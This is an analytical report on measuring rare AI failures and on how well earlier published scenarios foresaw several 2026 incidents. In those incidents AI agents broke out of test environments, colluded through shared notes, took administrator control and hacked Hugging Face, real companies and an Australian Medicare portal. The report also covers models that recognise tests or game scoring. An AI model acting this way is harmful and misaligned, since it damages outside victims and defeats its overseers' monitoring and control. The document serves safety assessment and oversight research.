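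A test can also miss failures that occur. This matters a good deal for AI because nobody can read three million transcripts, so a developer will probably have another model grade them. If the grader detects 80% of failures, three million runs that it marks as clean support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 800,000, slightly weaker than the one in a million that a perfect grader would support. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, the runs provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

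### How much prior evidence can save

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on what the assessor assumed beforehand. To use prior knowledge without exaggerating it, the paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one limited belief they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic full set of beliefs that fits it.

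Suppose the target is one failure in a million runs, and an assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is no worse than one in ten million. The most pessimistic version puts that 90% exactly at one in ten million and the other 10% just above one in a million. The assessor reaches 95% confidence in the target when

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-n/10^7}}{0.9\,e^{-n/10^7} + 0.1\,e^{-n/10^6}} = 0.95,$$

which gives about 830,000 clean runs, well below three million. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start would need about 5.7 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about road testing, where fairly high initial confidence could bring the necessary distance down to something feasible.

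The developer and regulator then argue about where the 90% comes from. The developer would probably cite its previous model's record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from before a software change to after it. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which is often in dispute when a new AI model has new abilities.

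The same paper describes staged deployment, in which safe operation on a small scale gradually supports operation on a larger one. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 10,000 clean uses has about a 9% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses and a 99% chance in the next million. A slow release therefore limits the damage while evidence accumulates. It is less reassuring when a single failure would be a disaster, since the first bad result might come too late to help.

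### Assumptions that AI breaks

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble independent draws from real use. AI developers can rarely claim this.

If Larkfield makes its 10,000 test tasks by changing the names and dates in 100 templates, the runs from one template may nearly always succeed or fail together. Larkfield then has closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to runs in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails, but an assessor still has to judge how strong the connection might be.

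Systems are also used under different conditions from those in which they were tested. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to work out its reliability in one setting from a result in another.

The model changes too, and a repair can introduce a new fault, so a strict tester would restart the count of clean runs after every repair. A developer that adjusts its model or tools each week may have three million clean runs from a version that is no longer in use.

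People also attack AI systems. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses can become common if someone finds the prompt that triggers it, because they can send that prompt repeatedly and publish it. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that 13 recent models averaged 0.71 out of 1 for awareness of their situation, including awareness of monitoring.

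### Forecasting from failures that almost happened

A test run with no failures can still contain information about rare ones. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that haven't yet appeared.

For each test query, researchers measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then examine the ten queries with the highest probabilities and study how $p$ for the worst query, the one with the highest probability, grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory suggests that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

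Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. In natural logarithms, $-\log p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%. An ordinary test that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have been clean.

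Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler one. Overestimating is the better error because an underestimate gives a developer false comfort.

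To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller trial sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. Another set of experiments used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would resist being switched off. Those forecasts were also close, but Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

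The researchers also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is more than 99%. A developer that looks only for a prompt that reliably breaks its model would miss this risk.

A regulator can rely on such forecasts only within limits. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model answers billions of queries. The test queries came from the same source as the queries they were used to predict, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures. The line also depends on only ten points. Within those limits, forecasting still improves on counting clean runs, because it can give a warning before anything has gone wrong.

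Several methods from 2026 try to measure a very small probability directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an unsafe copy of the model, where harmful answers are more likely, and corrects for the difference in probability. If an answer has a probability of one in a million in the original and one in ten in the copy, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand samples would contain about 100 such answers, giving an estimate of one in a million without millions of runs.

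The copy has to fail in the same ways as the original, though. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) shows that if the copy seldom gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original and spend more of the effort on partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful. But in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found existing methods fragile for the rarest events. Estimates for these events can come out as zero, so an official who sees a zero should ask whether the method could have produced a nonzero estimate.

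### Twenty scenarios and 400 tests

Each of these methods needs someone to define the failure first, and scenarios can supply that definition. For example, Huang and colleagues turned 20 loss-of-control scenarios into 400 test cases.

The scenarios fall into four groups: an agent that changes itself without permission, one that undermines rival agents, one that pursues a hidden goal, and several that cooperate to get around a restriction. Each scenario combines a motive, an ability and a way of evading monitoring. The team wrote 20 cases for each and ran them in closed simulations. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful task and a monitoring model didn't detect it.

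The team also checked whether 29 cheaper, narrower tests could predict failures in the longer scenarios. It used the tests to give each of 13 models a risk score, multiplying the model's scores for motive, ability and evasion. A model therefore scores high overall only if it scores fairly high on all three.

Across models, the correlation between the risk score and the average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, a standard 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.5 to 0.95. Across pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. The score therefore looks useful for deciding which models to examine first, but much less useful for predicting whether a given model will fail in a given scenario.

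The team also used the tests to reduce failures in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which initially failed in 32% of the cases. Extra training aimed at its worst motives cut this to 25%, and also telling the monitor which tricks the model tended to use lowered it to 22%. The monitoring advice helped most in the scenarios about undermining rivals, where it alone reduced failures from 48% to 37%. This is good evidence about the safeguards because the cases stayed the same while the safeguards changed, but the team tried them on only one model.

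The suite's 400 cases cover 20 scenarios, and the 20 cases in each differ only in surface details, so in some respects the suite has only 20 tests. Even if the cases were independent, a model that passed all 20 in a scenario could still fail in up to 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they need more realistic simulations and that nobody can safely check the score against a real loss of control.

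Most importantly, a 32% failure rate in the suite doesn't mean that the model fails in 32% of real uses, or in any other known share of them. The overall rate is

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i P(\text{situation } i) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{situation } i).$$

A scenario test can estimate how likely a system is to fail in the situations somebody wrote down, but not how often those situations occur, because the researchers chose them for their interest. Larkfield might find that its agent leaves the scope of the test in 30% of runs on a deliberately miswired network. To estimate how often this would happen in practice, Larkfield also needs to check its logs for how often contractors miswire networks.

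Scenario tests can still reveal a route to harm that random testing would take years to find. They can also show that an alarm doesn't work, and the alarm needs repairing however rarely the tested situation arises.

### The scenarios nobody wrote

Unlike scenarios, random tests from real use don't need a list of possible failures. If an agent fails in a way that nobody imagined, the failure still counts, as long as somebody recognises it. After $n$ clean tests, the rule of three therefore puts an upper bound of $3/n$ on the combined rate of all failures, imagined or not. Scenarios can deal with much rarer failures, but only those that somebody described. Both methods can miss a failure that nobody imagined and that happens at a rate below $3/n$.

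Larkfield could use its near-miss log to estimate how likely the next near miss is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that this chance is roughly the share of past events that are the only one of their kind. If the log holds 200 near misses and 12 of them are one-offs, the chance is about 6%. But Larkfield can't estimate the chance of a new kind of catastrophe this way, because the log contains no catastrophes.

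Carpenter and colleagues point out that probability theory applies to events that people can describe and tell apart. So if Larkfield writes 1% beside "any other route", no test would show whether that is a better estimate than 0.01%.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle an uncertain assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Applied to a list of scenarios, this gives

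$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure} \mid \text{list complete}) + P(\text{list incomplete}).$$

If the listed scenarios add up to one chance in a million a year, and Larkfield is 99% sure that its list is complete, the limit is just over 1%. That limit is very pessimistic, because most missing scenarios wouldn't happen in any given year. But nearly all of it comes from the chance that the list is incomplete, so making the listed scenarios ten times safer would hardly change it. Few people who have run a what-if session would claim to be 99% sure that their list was complete.

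Another option is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a number. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Larkfield could install a switch that disconnects the test network, whatever route the agent is using to escape. Somebody would still have to know when to press it, and the alarm might miss a route nobody had imagined. A timer that cuts the connection every hour unless an engineer renews it would avoid that problem, though it would interrupt some tests.

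## Whether developers' scenarios foresaw the agent incidents of 2026

Nobody can tell how much a list of scenarios leaves out until an incident occurs. In 2026, agents from at least three developers broke into other organisations' computers during testing or training. Readers can now compare these incidents with what developers and their advisers had published beforehand.

### Marking a scenario after the event

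Only documents written before an incident should count as foreseeing it. Larkfield's ruined weekend, for example, does not count because it draws on the Anthropic incidents. Developers may also have better unpublished scenarios, so the grades below apply only to published ones.

A fair marker would grade four things separately:

- the kind of event, here an agent breaking into a stranger's computer without anyone telling it to
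- the pathway, meaning how that would come about
- the safeguard that would fail
- the response, meaning who would notice, who could stop the agent and who would tell the victim

A hospital can predict a fire without predicting that someone will have locked the fire doors. If its prediction gets only one overall grade, readers can't tell that it was right about the fire but wrong about the doors.

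An overall grade favors vague scenarios the most. Of 100 different incidents that a developer might suffer, "An AI system escapes human control and causes harm" might fit 90, so it would probably look right whatever happened, but it wouldn't help the developer decide which of the 90 to prepare for. "Agents with impossible tasks join forces to cheat in a test" might fit two. If one of those two then happens, the writer probably understood something about the danger, unless they had also published 500 other specific guesses.

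Markers who know the outcome will too easily find matches between a scenario and what happened. One way to limit this is to mix the real incident with several invented ones and ask someone who hasn't followed the news which of them the scenario describes. If it describes them all, it gets no credit for the real one. Without such a test, the grades depend on the markers' judgement.

### The earlier documents

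The EU Code, with its mandatory scenarios for loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, and California's SB 53 both date from 2025.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were getting better at working on their own. It also said that models increasingly recognised tests and found loopholes in them. What happened in July was similar, although the experts were worried about tests missing dangerous abilities rather than about tests harming strangers.

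OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards for models with strong hacking skills, but it listed models that undermine safeguards only as a subject for further research. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk considered whether a model with aims of its own might escape or sabotage the company's work. Meta's framework of April 2026 included scenarios in which the company loses its ability to monitor a model.

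The closest match is older than all of these. In September 2024, OpenAI described a hacking test in the system card (a safety report published with a release) for its o1 model. The target computer had failed to start, which made the task impossible as set. Through a mistake in the test set-up, the model found it could access the software running the test, and it used that access to get the answer. OpenAI noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible, but considered the behaviour harmless. It was harmless that time because the model never left OpenAI's machines.

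There were other near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents disobeyed users, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR seems to have compiled the list in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents reached Australia or Hugging Face.

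### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of behaviour that had started in training at least two months earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 8 May an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software to the test machines. Other agents then began to leave each other notes on the same service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

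OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop this. In late May an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm went off, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, so they rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. The response leaders didn't realise what the notes meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

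The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using passwords that other people had left exposed and previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own systems only on 20 July, after a separate alarm about them, and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

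METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It is based on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but reasoned that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

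*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Impossible tasks again played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the events in May, so the account of those early warnings is OpenAI's own, though it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

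### Hacking tests with an open connection

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest incident dated from April. All three involved tests that the contractor Irregular had helped to provide. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

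In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs, and carried on each time after recognising that the system was real. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to treating everything as a simulation. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic sensibly warns against concluding from three incidents that newer models behave better.

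It saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing its own goal. The escape Anthropic had written about in 2025 involved a model with hidden aims, whereas these models were doing a badly set-up exercise.

Spot checks might easily have missed all of this. Someone who read a random 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the six. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

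Google had a similar incident in May, when a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The outlet calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest was in April. Irregular has also tested models for OpenAI. A contractor's mistake can recur at every developer it serves, as with Larkfield's shared template.

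### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into the Australian statistics portal was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test. When it couldn't get some of the data from one health agency, it turned to the portal, which covers Medicare, the public health insurance system. It got past the portal's restrictions, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

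ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages the government gave parliament. The break-in took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after that, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

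OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The EU Code, which OpenAI had already signed, gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. A month was long by that standard, although the rule doesn't protect Australia and OpenAI could argue that a breach of general statistics wasn't serious.

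The email went to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and rated the incident as low impact.

### The grades

The table compares the three best-documented cases with the earlier documents.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
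|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Yes. The EU Code names loss of control and large cyberattacks | Partly. Anthropic's 2025 report covers an escape, but by a model with its own aims | Partly. SB 53 covers a cyberattack without human oversight, but only a catastrophic one |
| Pathway | Partly. The o1 card has a model getting round an impossible test, but not hundreds working together | No. None has a model that takes strangers' computers for part of a simulation | Partly. The o1 card shows the same persistence, but in a hacking test |
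| Safeguard that failed | Partly. Meta's framework covers a loss of monitoring, but not tests that nobody monitored properly in the first place | Partly. The o1 card describes a mistake in a test set-up, but not an open connection to the internet | No. None suggests that an ordinary research task needs watching as closely as a hacking test |
| Response | No. None has staff who see an alarm and let the test continue | No. None has both the developer and the victims failing to notice | No. None has a warning that sits in a public inbox |

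The grades get worse further down the table. The writers were fairly good at naming a type of disaster but poor at imagining what people would do during one. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do.

A more generous assessor could give full credit for the Hugging Face pathway, because persistence on impossible tasks was central to it. A stricter one would remove the "yes" in the first row, because "loss of control" also describes many events that didn't happen. A better rating in the bottom row would be harder to justify.

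### Was it enough to name the risk?

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it would be unfair to fault a developer for failing to predict a particular software flaw. It knew that a model with hacking skills might misuse them, which is why it ran the tests in a closed-off environment. It says it had "tested and validated" that environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. It calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. One of the independent investigators described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence as "an absolutely wild incident".

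But even without predicting the flaw, OpenAI could have asked what would happen if the test environment failed, for whatever reason. The answer in June would have been that its best monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, weren't running on these evaluations, although they covered much of the company's other work. Anthropic could have asked the same question about Irregular's network, and checking the connection before each test would have answered it.

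OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Even an earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff got an alarm on 27 June and let the test run.

The Hugging Face case therefore looks more like Silicon Valley Bank, where people were warned and did too little, than like a failure to imagine the risk. Anthropic's case is closer to a scenario that nobody had tested. Better scenario writing might have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, which needed a rule about when to stop.

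The o1 episode is harder to judge. In 2024, a scenario writer could have used it to ask what would follow if the next mistake in a test set-up let a model reach outside the company. But developers publish many odd anecdotes about their models, and most come to nothing. Still, the question would have taken only an afternoon to consider, and a writer could have asked it without thinking an escape likely.

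### What developers changed

OpenAI's most useful change reverses the decision of 27 June. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also deciding in advance who may stop a test and who may restart one. It now requires monitoring for any training or evaluation in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

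OpenAI now also designs its research systems on the assumption that any single machine or service may already be compromised, and says that organisations should stop assuming sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It is extending its tests for misbehaviour to models it does not plan to release, such as the one that led the attack. It also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

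Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and wrote that "we need to change how we model such threats". It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised some of its work.

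Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from the companies themselves, though one later incident provides a partial check. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that staff now watch models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this had enabled the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than the earlier delay of almost three months, but an agent had still got into a government database. OpenAI therefore seems to have improved its response faster than its containment.

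At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is reassuring only if the search would have detected such a case.

Neither company's account compares the incidents with a scenario the company had written beforehand. To check whether the risk assessment has changed, an official could ask for the 1 July and current versions of the scenario files.

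### How officials found out

The European Commission heard about the July incidents in private briefings and about some other cases from the press. The Hugging Face attack came to light because the victim noticed it. Developers then searched their old records and found Anthropic's incidents and, apparently, the Medicare one. Officials do not seem to have uncovered any of these incidents by asking questions.

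Australia's experience suggests that meetings between leaders aren't enough. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for weeks. If regular meetings had opened with a set question, such as whether any agent had entered an outside system since the last meeting, OpenAI would have had to answer or say that it was still checking.

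On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Two days later a minister's aide read about them in the news and asked Services Australia whether the Medicare breach would be next. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Developers can reasonably take time to repair a flaw before telling the public, but the victim needs to know straight away.

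In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misbehaving models and of cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a new regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers thought anyone should have foreseen the breach.

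The government hasn't said how soon companies will have to report an intrusion. If the reporting period starts when a developer discovers the intrusion, even a one-day limit would have removed only the 29 days OpenAI spent checking its facts. The 54 days before that passed because nobody was watching the agent, and only a monitoring rule would have shortened that delay.
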